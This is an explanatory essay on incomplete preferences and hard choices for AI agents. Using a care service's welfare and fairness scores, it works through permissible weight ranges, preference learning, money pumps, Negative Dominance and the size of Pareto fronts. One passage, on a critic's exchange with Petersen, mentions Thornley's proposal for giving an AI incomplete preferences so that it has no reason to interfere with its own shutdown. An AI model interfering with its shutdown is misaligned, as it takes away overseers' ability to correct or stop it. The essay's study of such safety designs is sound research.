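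We can apply the rule to the earlier scores for welfare, fairness and continuity of care, which were (10, 2, 6) for A and (2, 10, 2) for C. Suppose an option counts as better if it scores at least as well on two of the three and trails by less than 5 points on the other. A leads on welfare and continuity but trails by 8 points on fairness, so it fails. C fails too because it leads only on fairness, so the two are incomparable. If the limit were 9 points, A would be better. The rule can therefore classify a choice as hard, but only because someone has decided how large a loss of fairness is too large.

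Wang wants agents to recognize hard choices mainly because many moral views contain no exact exchange rates between values. If every ethicist were certain that efficiency and fairness both matter and that no precise weighting of them is correct, there would be no moral disagreement or uncertainty to handle. But an agent that always applied one exact weighting would still rank options that all the ethicists considered incommensurable.

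### Asking a person to decide

In *Human in the Loop!* (2024), Chang proposes that machines should recognize hard choices and hand them to people. The proposal depends on distinguishing parity from other reasons for not ranking two options. Chang thinks that nothing about the options themselves forbids a coin toss if a machine is uncertain which is better, if they cannot be compared at all, or if a vague concept leaves the answer open. When options are on a par, Chang thinks their parity never justifies a coin toss, although an outside reason such as lack of time might.

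Wang agrees that current designs make no room for hard choices but has several objections to the proposal:

- It does not specify whether the machine is a language model that advises people or a system that acts on its own, such as a self-driving car.
- It does not explain why machines must recognize hard choices, when people have long let ordinary software decide things for them without requiring this.
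- Stopping to ask can defeat the purpose of automation. A car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous.
- It defines hard choices by the reasons an agent has, but in Wang's view no existing AI system responds to reasons.
- Some hard choices, such as Lisbon or Barcelona, are fine to settle by a coin toss.

The objection about time is strong for a car in traffic, but it is weak for choosing a policy from a Pareto front because that usually happens before the agent starts work. The care committee can take a month to choose between A and C, and the agent can then follow the chosen policy each week without further permission. However, the front does not show which choices the agent should hand over to people. An agent that asked for help whenever neither option dominated the other would also ask about A and (100, 1.9), and with many objectives it might ask about almost everything.

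### A range of permissible weights

A committee that cannot agree on an exact weight may still agree that some weights are unreasonable. Suppose it accepts any welfare weight from 0.4 to 0.6, so that a point of fairness is worth between two thirds of a point and one and a half points of welfare. The committee can call one option better than another if the first scores at least as high at every weight in the range and higher at one or more. If each option scores higher than the other at some weight in the range, the two are incommensurable.

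| Option | Welfare, fairness | Score at weight 0.4 | Score at weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 2 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| A+ | 11, 3 | 6.2 | 7.8 |
| B | 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2, 10 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| New policy | 100, 1.9 | 41.14 | 60.76 |

The weights 0.4 and 0.6 rank A and C in opposite orders, so the two are incommensurable. A+ and C are also incommensurable, as the small-improvement test requires. The policy with scores (100, 1.9) does not dominate A, but it is better than A because its weighted score is far higher at both ends of the weight range. Checking the two ends is enough because the difference between two options' weighted scores changes at a constant rate as the weight changes.

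The range of permissible weights also determines which improvements count as small. Adding more than 1.6 points to both of A's scores would make it better than C at every permissible weight. For example, a policy with scores (12, 4) would beat C by 7.2 to 6.8 at a weight of 0.4, and by a wider margin at higher weights.

*Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (Hájek and Rabinowicz, 2021) develops this idea more generally. It represents a comparison between two things by all the orderings a person could permissibly adopt, which need not come from linear weights. In an analogy that Wang quotes, these orderings are like jurors in one person's head. An option is better if all the jurors prefer it, and two options are incommensurable if it is permissible to prefer either. On a related account by Rabinowicz, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, options are on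 a par when it is permissible to prefer either. A set of permissible weights can therefore represent parity without the further claim that a coin toss would be wrong.

Hájek and Rabinowicz also allow comparability to come in degrees. A+ scores higher than C at every weight above 0.4375, which is about 81% of the range from 0.4 to 0.6, whereas A scores higher than C over only half of it, so A+ is closer than A to being better than C. In *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) call such degrees a step forward, but argue that using them to solve a particular puzzle about population size has a serious drawback. To use percentages, the care committee would also have to decide how to count the weights, because counting equal steps in the exchange rate instead of equal steps in the weight would give a different figure.

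Wang suggests building an agent on the same principle. It would contain several reward models, each with its own fixed weights on the objectives, and would treat an option as better only if all the models agreed. If they disagreed, it would classify the choice as hard and could then ask a person, pick at random or follow some other instruction. Wang presents this as a concept rather than a tested design, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

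The proposal resembles robust optimization, in which a designer seeks a decision that works acceptably across a range of possible weights. Robust optimization assumes that one of the weights is correct but unknown, whereas Wang's ensemble assumes that no single weight is correct. This difference can change what the agent should do. If the correct weight is unknown and every value from 0.4 to 0.6 is equally likely, the agent has a reason to use the average, 0.5, and A+ beats C by 7 to 6. If no weight is correct, the agent doesn't have that reason to use the average.

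### Two rules for what may be chosen

A range can still leave several policies that no other policy beats, and rules differ on which of them are acceptable. One rule, which the economist Amartya Sen calls maximization and decision theorists also call maximality, permits any option unless another available option is better. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, which permits an option only if it is best by at least one of the relevant standards.

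The two rules can disagree about B. Suppose the committee accepts any welfare weight from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Policy | Score at 0.2 | Score at 0.5 | Score at 0.8 | Permitted by maximality | Permitted by Levi's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 | 6 | 8.4 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | Yes | No |
| C | 8.4 | 6 | 3.6 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | No | No |

B beats A at a weight of 0.2 and beats C at 0.8, so neither A nor C is better than B at every permissible weight. Maximality therefore permits B. But B is an unsupported policy, meaning it does not rank first at any weight, so Levi's rule rejects it. Both rules reject D because B is always better than D.

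Levi's rule has the advantage that someone could defend the chosen policy as best on some permissible view. B is not best at any weight in this range. A supporter of maximality can reply that B's critics do not agree on a replacement, since those who put a high weight on welfare want A, but those who put a high weight on fairness consider A worse than B.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Levi's rule with an option that ranks second of three on each of two considerations. Levi thought choosing it would be unjustified, but the entry raises the question of whether this is still plausible if the option is only slightly behind the best one on each. Suppose the service finds a policy with scores (9, 9). If the only standards are welfare alone and fairness alone, Levi's rule rules out the policy in favor of A and C. If the standards are all the weights from 0.2 to 0.8, the policy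 is best at every weight, so the rule requires it. The rule is much more reasonable when the standards include compromises between the objectives.

For the same reason, an ensemble needs more than two reward models to apply Levi's rule reliably, even though two are enough to compare a pair of policies. If one model uses a weight of 0.2 and the other uses 0.8, neither would rank a policy with scores (6.5, 6.5) first, because that policy is best only at weights close to 0.5.

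### What choosing a range commits the committee to

Choosing the range is a moral judgement, and its width affects which policies survive. In the last column of the table, B is considered alongside A, C and D only.

| Permissible welfare weights | A and C | A+ and C | (100, 1.9) and A | Is B permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | Equally good | A+ is better | (100, 1.9) is better | No |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Incommensurable | Incommensurable | (100, 1.9) is better | No |
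| 0.2 to 0.8 | Incommensurable | Incommensurable | (100, 1.9) is better | By maximality only |
| 0 to 1 | Incommensurable | Incommensurable | Incommensurable | By maximality only |

In the last row, one policy is better than another exactly when it dominates the other. Ranking by Pareto dominance is therefore equivalent to treating every linear weight as permissible, including a weight of zero on welfare. A scores higher than (100, 1.9) only when the weight on welfare is below about 0.001. A committee that excludes weights that low can rank (100, 1.9) above A and still leave the difficult comparisons open.

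If a committee narrows the range further, to between 0.4 and 0.6, it rules out B, because A and C both score at least 5.2 throughout that range and B scores 5. The committee may not notice this if it thinks it has only ruled out extremists. Under maximality, B survives only if the range extends to 0.375 or lower and to 0.625 or higher. Someone could therefore exclude B without arguing against it by proposing a range that sounds moderate.

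A range of weights depends on the units of the scores, as a single weight does. If the service doubles all its fairness scores, C beats A at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, and the two are no longer incommensurable. To keep its original judgements, the committee would have to change the range to roughly 0.57 to 0.75.

A range still requires precision, because it replaces one exact number with two. The committee may find it as hard to explain why 0.39 is impermissible as why 0.5 is correct. But people with different views can more easily agree on a range than on a single number. A member who favors 0.45 and another who favors 0.55 can both accept 0.4 to 0.6, and the exact endpoints matter only when two options are nearly tied at one of them.

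The committee must also decide whether to allow nonlinear rankings. Suppose it permits ranking policies by the lower of their two scores. B comes first among the original four policies on that ranking, so Levi's rule now permits B. But the same ranking puts A above (100, 1.9), because A's lower score is 2. The two policies become incommensurable again, despite the 90-point difference in welfare. To keep B available and avoid this result, the committee could instead use a milder nonlinear function, such as welfare multiplied by fairness. This also puts B first among the original four, but it ranks (100, 1.9) far above A, by 190 to 20.

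### Incomparability in preference data

To teach AI systems what people want, developers often ask people which of two outputs is better. The answers are hard to interpret if people have to choose even when they consider the options incommensurable. As Wang points out, someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or come to prefer it by thinking about it, and the recorded choice is the same in all three cases.

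*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a fully rational person can look irrational to a learner that assumes a single utility function. In the paper's model, the person has two utility functions and, when forced to choose between incomparable options, combines them with a weight that varies slightly each time. The learner interprets the resulting variation as random errors, which are more frequent when the objectives conflict.

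Suppose a committee member's welfare weight averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05. She chooses A+ over C whenever her weight is above 0.4375, which happens about 89% of the time, and chooses C the other 11%. She never chooses A over A+, because no weight favors A. A learner that fits one weight to her answers will estimate a weight near 0.5, treat her choices of C as mistakes, and conclude that A+ is better than C. She would deny that if she could answer that neither is better.

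The result depends on how people make forced choices. Someone who always used the same weight as a tie-breaker would look consistent, so the learner would never detect that she found the options incommensurable.

Evidence suggests that people's stated preferences are unstable when objectives conflict. Cailloux and Destercke describe an experiment about a polluted beach. One program would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and another would clean it partly for $250,000. Of 104 people who chose directly between the programs, 48% chose the complete clean-up. The researchers asked another 170 people what would make the two programs equally attractive, and only 12% of their answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke conclude that people lack a clear preference between some options. They define a preference as an attraction that stays the same when irrelevant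 details change, so by definition a reversal is evidence that the person has no preference. Someone who believes that people always have complete preferences could reply that one of the two questions measures them badly.

A learner can let people say that two options are incomparable instead of forcing a choice. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) have an expert compare two episodes and give one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. Learners often discard pairs that the expert cannot rank, but Drago and colleagues treat these pairs as information about where the objectives conflict. They use the expert's answers to infer a separate reward for each objective.

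Their model gives each possible answer a score, and answers with higher scores are more likely. With two objectives, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the first option's advantage on each, which is negative where it is behind. The scores are:

- first is better: (δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- second is better: −(δ₁ + δ₂)/2
- equivalent: α
- incomparable: γ|δ₁ − δ₂|/√2 + β

The numbers α and β measure how readily the expert answers "equivalent" or "incomparable", and γ measures the expert's sensitivity to conflict. Each answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. We can apply the model to the care service by using its welfare and fairness scores as the expert's utilities and setting α to 1 and β to 0.

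| Comparison | δ₁, δ₂ | Most likely answer if γ = 0.5 | Most likely answer if γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 8, −8 | Incomparable | Incomparable |
| A+ and C | 9, −7 | Incomparable | Incomparable |
| (100, 1.9) and A | 90, −0.1 | First is better | Incomparable |

Drago and colleagues describe incomparability as a conflict in which neither option dominates the other. If experts followed that definition strictly, they would also call (100, 1.9) and A incomparable, and the learner could infer only the Pareto ordering from their answers. But with γ at 0.5, the model predicts that an expert will find A and C incomparable and still prefer (100, 1.9) to A. The sensitivity to conflict therefore works much like the width of a range of weights, and the learner can estimate it from the expert's answers.

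The extra answer makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements can have a convex loss for every answer. When a loss is not convex, an algorithm that reduces it step by step may get stuck before reaching the lowest value and settle on rewards that fit the answers poorly. The method also assumes that the designer knows how many objectives the expert has in mind.

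Even with four answers available, people may not use the labels as intended. Wang doubts that ordinary respondents can reliably tell incommensurable options from equally good ones, or from options they are unsure about. Training a small group of experts to do so would make the data less representative. Cailloux and Destercke mention a proposal by Danan and Ziegelmeyer that avoids asking people for a label. It counts two options as incomparable for someone who would pay a small amount to postpone the choice. An indifferent person would have no reason to pay, but someone who was uncertain and hoped to learn more might also pay.

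## Repeated and risky choices without a complete ranking

An agent that leaves A and C unranked can still pick one and run it. Problems may arise when it has to choose several times in a row, or between gambles whose results it cannot rank. The simplest such agent ranks policies by Pareto dominance alone and picks arbitrarily when neither dominates the other.

### A money pump

A money pump is a series of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Suppose the care service is about to run A+, the improved version of A with scores (11, 3), when its staffing contractor makes two offers:

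1. The service may swap A+ for C, which scores (2, 10). Neither dominates the other, so the agent may accept.
2. It may then swap C for A, which scores (10, 2). Again neither dominates the other, so the agent may accept.

If it accepts both offers, it ends with A, which is one point worse than A+ on each objective. Unlike the waste across visits and deliveries, this loss does not depend on adding scores, because the service runs only its final policy.

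*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) uses pumps of this kind to argue that rational preferences must be complete. This one works because C is unranked against both A+ and A, which is the pattern the small-improvement test detects. A committee with a fixed welfare weight of 0.5 would refuse the first swap, because it ranks A+ above C.

The agent's ranking permits each swap but requires neither, so Gustafsson calls the pump non-forcing. A contractor could not rely on the pump, because the agent might keep C. But Gustafsson holds that whether someone is rational should not depend on the situations they happen to face, so rational preferences must not lead to such a loss in any possible situation, however unlikely the offers are.

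### What the pump assumes

Three traits of the agent in this example together make the loss possible. It is myopic, so it considers each offer without regard to later ones. It has no memory, so at the second offer it compares C with A and ignores A+. And it picks arbitrarily between unranked policies, so it may accept both offers. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, stresses that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false.

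The simplest repair is to have the agent swap only for something better than what it has, instead of picking arbitrarily. It then keeps A+ and avoids the loss. But suppose it starts with A, may swap A for C, and may then swap C for A+. It refuses C because C does not dominate A, so it misses the certain gain of reaching A+.

Planning ahead is not enough by itself either. An agent that sees both offers coming can plan to end with C, but it may reconsider when the second offer arrives. If it then compares only C and A, it finds A just as acceptable and may take it.

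### Refusing anything worse than an option passed up

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit Thornley with the observation that an agent can avoid the pump if it never accepts an offer worse than an option it turned down earlier. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops this into a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. A plan is permissible at a given point if and only if it meets two conditions:

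- (a) it is strongly maximal at that point;
- (b) no other such plan "was previously more choiceworthy".

Strong maximality comes from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). The agent first discards every option that is worse than another, then discards any option that is exactly as good as a discarded one. For an agent that ranks by dominance, the second step changes nothing, because two policies are equally good only if they have the same scores. Condition (a) therefore rules out plans whose result is dominated by something the agent can still reach. Condition (b) adds the memory by also comparing the plan with plans that were available earlier.

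In the pump, the agent may keep A+ or swap it for C, but it may not then swap C for A, because A+ was available at the start and dominates A. In the reverse case, the agent starts with A, and condition (a) rules out keeping it because A+ is still available. The agent must accept C and may then keep it or swap it for A+.

Petersen proves that an agent following the rule never carries out a plan that is worse than another available plan, provided it knows which choices it will face. The result also covers chance events, as long as their probabilities do not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A version that works backwards from the last choice does not need that restriction.

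The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences. The agent refuses A in favor of C, but it never preferred A to C. But someone with cyclic preferences, who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, can only stop trading by refusing an option they prefer to the one they have.

Resolute choice, a principle Edward McClennen introduced in 1990, also blocks the pump. A resolute agent picks a plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would later prefer to do something else. The care agent faces no such conflict here, because if it planned to run C, it has no preference for A when the second offer arrives. Critics may find it odd to act on a plan one no longer prefers, but that objection does not apply to this case.

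### Gustafsson's reply and a forcing pump

Gustafsson assumes Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that a rational choice depends only on the options that are still open. By the second offer, the agent can no longer get A+, and A is no worse than C, so the agent has no reason to refuse A. Both the memory rule and resolute choice violate this principle.

On this view the mistake must lie in the first swap. Gustafsson argues as follows:

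1. Swapping A+ for C and then C for A is irrational, because the agent could have kept A+.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational but the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices is irrational.
3. By Decision-Tree Separability, the second swap is not irrational, so the first one is.
4. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent later does. The first swap is therefore irrational even if the agent would have kept C.

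The argument supports a rule of precaution, which says that the agent should not give up an option for a later choice that might leave it with something worse and cannot leave it with something better. Precaution blocks the two-offer pump but exposes the agent to a longer one. Suppose the agent holds A+ and can receive up to four offers, which stop once it accepts one. We work backwards from the last offer.

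| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses | What precaution implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | (1, 9) | A+ | It may do either |
| Third | C | A+ or (1, 9) | It accepts, because C dominates (1, 9) and A+ does not dominate C |
| Second | (9, 1) | C | It may do either |
| First | A | (9, 1) or C | It accepts, because A dominates (9, 1) and C does not dominate A |

The agent accepts the first offer and runs A, although it could have kept A+ by refusing all four offers. This money pump is forcing because precaution requires the agent to accept.

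An agent with Petersen's rule escapes this pump too. If it reaches the fourth offer, it refuses (1, 9) because it has already passed up C, which dominates (1, 9). It can therefore safely refuse the first three offers. The longer pump works only on an agent that guards against its later choices instead of deciding to keep A+ throughout.

Gustafsson considers an agent that is certain it will break ties safely, and replies that his argument for precaution assumes nothing about what the agent expects itself to do. He adds that if the agent were rationally required to follow its tie-breaking rule, Decision-Tree Separability would be false. The dispute is therefore about whether that principle holds. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) acknowledge that money pumps against incomplete preferences need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic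 preferences.

The sunk-cost objection is strongest when circumstances have changed. If half the nurses have resigned since the service passed up A+, the fact that A+ was once possible seems a poor reason to refuse A now. But when all the offers belong to one decision, remembering A+ protects the agent from a loss and leaves it no worse off by its own standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the replies by Thornley and Petersen seriously challenge the claim that rationality requires Decision-Tree Separability. A designer does not have to settle that question, because an artificial agent can keep a list of the policies it has passed up whether or not rationality requires it to.

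### Whether memory amounts to adopting weights

An agent that swaps A+ for C and then refuses A behaves like one with a welfare weight of at most 0.4375, since C scores at least as high as A+ only at those weights. The agent may therefore seem to have adopted weights after all.

The agent's later choices need not fit those weights. Suppose the contractor unexpectedly offers a policy with scores (12, 2). A+ does not dominate this policy, so the memory rule allows the agent to give up C for it. This swap is consistent only with a welfare weight of about 0.444 or more. No single set of linear weights fits both swaps, although a nonlinear function could.

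No strictly increasing function fits some other sequences of choices, such as the earlier case of choosing A over C and later C over A+. The memory rule allows this sequence too, because nothing the agent has passed up dominates C. If only the final policy counts, the agent has also lost nothing, since that policy is undominated.

When offers come one at a time and the agent can always refuse, the memory rule keeps the agent on the Pareto front of everything it has been offered so far. The rule does not determine where on that front the agent ends up.

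In the comments on Petersen's post, a critic objects that the agent in effect picks a plan at the start and then acts as if its preferences were complete. The exchange concerns Thornley's proposal to give an AI system incomplete preferences so that it has no reason to interfere with its own shutdown. The critic argues that the agent's actual behavior matters for that purpose, not which other plans it was permitted to choose.

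Petersen replies that picking an option does not reveal a preference for it. An agent offered A, A+ and C may pick C today and A+ tomorrow. The agent is not indifferent between C and A+ either. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) explain in *Why Not Subagents?* that no single utility function can represent an agent that prefers A+ to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but its choice of direction was arbitrary.

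The care service's patients live under C, whatever else the agent might have picked, so the critic is right that they bear a definite trade-off. Petersen is also right that the agent's choice of C is a poor guide to what it will do next year.

The agent loses some freedom when it does not know which offers are coming. If it passes up A+ for C and then unexpectedly receives an offer of A, it must keep C, although it does not rank C above A. Petersen calls this effect trammelling and proves that it cannot occur unless new options appear. He also shows that when they do appear, the agent can still choose freely among at least as many options as there are "comparability classes", which are groups of options that the agent can rank against each other but not against options in other groups.

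This limit depends on the condition that if X is comparable with Y, and Y with Z, then X is comparable with Z. Pareto dominance does not always meet that condition, so the limit does not carry over to it in general. For example, A and D both dominate a policy with scores (3, 1), so each is comparable with it, but A and D are unranked against each other. Another of Petersen's results does apply to Pareto dominance, and it leaves the agent free to choose whenever the available options are all unranked against each other and no option the agent has encountered dominates any of them.

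### Gambles and sets of utility functions

Risk raises a different problem, which memory cannot solve. A coin toss between A and C averages (6, 6), which dominates B, although neither A nor C dominates B on its own. An agent that ranks only by dominance has to decide whether the toss is better than B.

Economists have long studied preferences that are incomplete in this way. In 1962, Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). Later work, including a 2004 paper by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, established conditions under which a set of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences over gambles, so that one gamble is at least as good as another if and only if every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility.

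For the care service, the set could contain every linear weighting of welfare and fairness. The table shows three of them.

| Welfare weight | A | C | Coin toss between A and C | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 8.4 | 3.6 | 6 | 5 |

The toss ranks above B under every weighting of welfare and fairness, so it is better than B. The chance of A puts it ahead when welfare has more weight, and the chance of C does so when fairness has more weight. Neither A nor C is itself better than B, since neither ranks above B under every weighting.

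### Negative Dominance

Lederman thinks there is something wrong with preferring the toss, because the service will run either A or C, not their average, and it prefers neither to B. He formalizes this as an axiom called Negative Dominance, under which gamble f is strictly preferred to gamble g only if some possible outcome of f is strictly preferred to some possible outcome of g.

With complete preferences, the axiom is hard to deny. In that case, it means that if the worst possible outcome of g is at least as good as the best of f, then g is at least as good as f. With incomplete preferences, the axiom is stronger, because it rules out preferring the toss to B.

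Lederman's first result is that four conditions cannot all hold:

- An option that scores at least as high on every objective is at least as good.
- An option is at least as good only if it scores at least as high on every objective.
- Every gamble is exactly as good as its vector of average scores.
- Negative Dominance.

The toss between A and C shows why. The toss is as good as (6, 6) by the third condition, and (6, 6) is better than B by the first two, so the toss is better than B even though neither A nor C is.

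Lederman's second result shows that giving up the third condition is not enough. One might give it up because an average conceals which scores occur together. A toss between (10, 10) and (2, 2) also averages (6, 6), but it could give the service a policy that dominates B. The second result replaces the third condition with two weaker ones. Under Unidimensional Expectations, a gamble is as good as its average when only one objective is uncertain. Under Independence, a gamble f is at least as good as a gamble g if and only if this remains true after both are mixed, in the same proportions, with any third gamble.

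We can adapt his proof to the care service:

1. A toss between (10, 5) and (0, 5) always gives a fairness score of 5 and averages 5 on welfare, so it is as good as B. So is a toss between (5, 10) and (5, 0).
2. By Independence, a gamble that gives each of these four results a probability of one quarter is also as good as B.
3. Improve (0, 5) to (0, 10) and (5, 0) to (10, 0). By Independence, the gamble is now better than B.
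4. Group the results differently. A toss between (5, 10) and (0, 10) is as good as (2.5, 10), and a toss between (10, 5) and (10, 0) is as good as (10, 2.5).
5. By Independence again, a toss between (2.5, 10) and (10, 2.5) is better than B. Neither policy dominates B, so this violates Negative Dominance.

The conflict can arise even if one policy can be better than another without dominating it. Suppose the committee accepts any welfare weight from 0.2 to 0.8. The policy (10, 2.5) then scores between 4 and 8.5, against 5 for B, and (2.5, 10) has the same range of scores. Both are unranked against B, so the proof still holds. If the committee accepts only weights from 0.4 to 0.6, both policies are better than B and no longer produce the conflict. But (10, 1) and (1, 10) are still unranked against B, and a coin toss between them averages (5.5, 5.5), which is better than B at every weight.

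### Which axiom to give up

| Position | Gives up | Coin toss between A and C compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| A set of linear utility functions | Negative Dominance | The toss is better |
| Lederman's theory | Independence | Unranked |
| A single linear utility function | Incompleteness | The toss is better |

Lederman keeps Negative Dominance and weakens Independence. In his theory, a gamble is as good as its average only if all its possible outcomes are comparable. This condition holds for the toss between (10, 10) and (2, 2) but not for the one between A and C. He proves this rule is consistent with Negative Dominance and with stochastic dominance, which favors a gamble that offers the same chances of better outcomes.

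One drawback of the theory is that it does not count the mixture in the second step of the proof as equally good as B, even though each toss is. The usual defence of such exceptions is that people care about how bad the worst result could be, but Lederman does not see how that defence could apply here. He has also found no simple formula that represents the theory's preferences. However, Gustafsson's case for Independence rules out a change from "equally good" to "unranked" only by assuming completeness, so someone who rejects his money-pump argument against incomplete preferences can reject that step too.

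Francis and Gustafsson argue against Negative Dominance with a choice between two job offers. One pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of vacation. The other is a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and vacation linearly would presumably prefer the first offer, even if they didn't prefer it to either possible result of the coin toss. Negative Dominance rules out this preference. They think that following it means caring about the overall ranking of outcomes itself, beyond the money and vacation it is supposed to reflect.

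They also reject the idea that we should adopt now any attitude we know we will have after the coin lands. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two tickets wins a small prize. You know you will prefer the winning ticket after the toss, but you should be indifferent between the two now. By the same reasoning, knowing that you will not prefer the result of the toss to B does not settle whether you should prefer the toss to B beforehand.

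The job example is persuasive, but it favors a certain compromise over a gamble between extremes, whereas the care service would be doing the reverse if it preferred the toss to B. A committee can accept the first preference without accepting the second by expanding its set of utility functions to include every function for which losses from an average matter at least as much as equal gains. This set includes linear weights and the lower of the two scores. A certain result of (6.5, 6.5) is then better than the toss, although it dominates neither A nor C. The toss and B are unranked because linear weights favor the toss and the lower score favors B. This committee keeps Independence and rejects Negative Dominance, but it does not treat a gamble as equal to its average scores.

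### Agents that compare expected value vectors

In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a value vector is an average over possible outcomes. An agent that ranks policies by comparing these vectors therefore treats each gamble as being as good as its average, which violates Negative Dominance. A designer who uses the standard definition of a value vector may make this choice without noticing.

The problem remains even if the agent cannot randomize, because the world is uncertain too. Suppose a new deterministic policy scores (10, 2) in years with a flu epidemic and (2, 10) in other years, and each kind of year is equally likely. Its value vector is (6, 6), so the standard method removes B from the front, even though the service would not get a result that dominates B in any year.

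A designer who accepts Negative Dominance has to record the possible results of each policy as well as their averages. The agent could then rank the new policy above B only if at least one of its possible results were better than B's. None of them is, so B stays on the list. A designer who rejects the axiom can keep comparing averages, but should be able to explain to patients why an average that no year will produce is a reason to give up B.

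## How large Pareto fronts become and what shrinking them requires

The care committee can discuss every policy on its front because there are only three. Other fronts contain thousands or millions, because extra objectives make it harder for one policy to dominate another and extra decisions multiply the policies available. People can't compare that many options, so they need a way to shrink the front before choosing, and each way of doing so involves a moral judgement.

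### More objectives

Suppose two policies have random scores that are independent across policies and objectives, with no ties. Each policy has a 1/2 chance of being ahead on any given objective, so with d objectives it has a 2^(−d) chance of being ahead on all of them. The chance that either policy dominates the other is twice that, or 2^(1−d), which is 1/2 for two objectives and 1/512 for ten.

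To see what happens with N random policies, take one of them and let qᵢ be the chance that another policy beats it on objective i. The chance that another policy dominates it is then the product of all the qᵢ. It stays on the front with probability

(1 − q₁q₂…q_d)^(N−1)

A policy that is exactly in the middle on every objective has each qᵢ equal to 1/2. If N is 1,000 and there are two objectives, each of the other policies has a 1/4 chance of dominating it, so it is almost certainly off the front. With ten objectives, that chance falls to 1/1,024, and the policy stays on the front 38% of the time.

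Averaging this probability over all possible scores and multiplying by N gives the expected size of the front. For a fixed number of objectives and a very large N, it is close to a simpler formula, which Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, take from earlier work:

(ln N)^(d−1) / (d−1)!

For 1,000 policies, ln N is about 6.91, so with three objectives the formula gives 6.91²/2, or about 24.

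| Objectives | Chance that either of two policies dominates | Formula for 1,000 policies | Exact average for 1,000 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 24 | 29 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 95 | 157 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 99 | 765 |

With ten objectives, 1,000 policies are too few for the formula to be accurate, and the true average size of the front is almost eight times the formula's estimate. If a designer gave each of Schwartz's ten basic values its own objective, discarding dominated policies would remove fewer than a quarter of 1,000 random policies.

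Ilienko and Jin prove that dominance removes almost none of N policies once the number of objectives exceeds about 2.885 ln N. For 1,000 policies, this threshold is about 20 objectives, where dominance removes one policy on average.

Real scores are not independent. Better routes raise both welfare and fairness, which makes a wasteful policy like D easier to dominate than the formula suggests. Conflict between objectives makes policies harder to dominate. If every extra point of welfare lowers fairness by a point, no policy dominates another, even with two objectives.

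### More decisions

A front cannot contain more policies than are available, but that number also grows quickly. Suppose the service has to make n yes-or-no decisions, and decision i gives 2^i points to either welfare or fairness. With three decisions, the stakes are 2, 4 and 8 points, and there are eight possible outcomes:

(0, 14), (2, 12), (4, 10), (6, 8), (8, 6), (10, 4), (12, 2), (14, 0)

Each combination of decisions gives a different welfare total, for the same reason that each whole number has only one binary form. Points that do not go to welfare go to fairness, so an outcome with more welfare always has less fairness. None of the 2^n outcomes of n decisions dominates another, so with 20 decisions the front contains all 1,048,576 outcomes.

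Yet two policies form a convex coverage set. The best policy gives every point to welfare if the welfare weight is above 0.5, and every point to fairness if it is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5 all outcomes tie, so either policy is optimal.

The example depends on very unequal stakes. With 20 decisions, the largest is worth 524,288 times as much as the smallest. If each decision were worth one point instead, the 1,048,576 policies would have only 21 different value vectors, from (20, 0) to (0, 20). A set that keeps one policy for each undominated value vector, which *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* calls a Pareto coverage set, would then have 21 members. But two policies that both score (10, 10) may visit different patients, so keeping only one assumes that the scores include everything that matters morally.

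Random variation in the points at stake also limits the growth. *Pareto Optimal Solutions for Smoothed Analysts* (2010) shows that the expected number of undominated outcomes then grows only like a power of n, for a fixed number of objectives. This would not help a service in which every random gain in welfare caused an equal loss of fairness, because all the outcomes would still be undominated.

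### One front, three summaries

Three methods can shrink the front of the 20 decisions, and no two of them keep the same policies.

| Method | What it keeps of the 1,048,576 outcomes | Moral judgement it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Linear weights | Two: every point to welfare, or every point to fairness | A point of fairness is always worth the same amount of welfare |
| Tolerance of 105,000 points | Ten, spread evenly along the front | Differences of up to about 5% of the range do not matter |
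| Lorenz dominance | Two, which both split the points almost equally | The objectives are interchangeable, and more equal scores are better |

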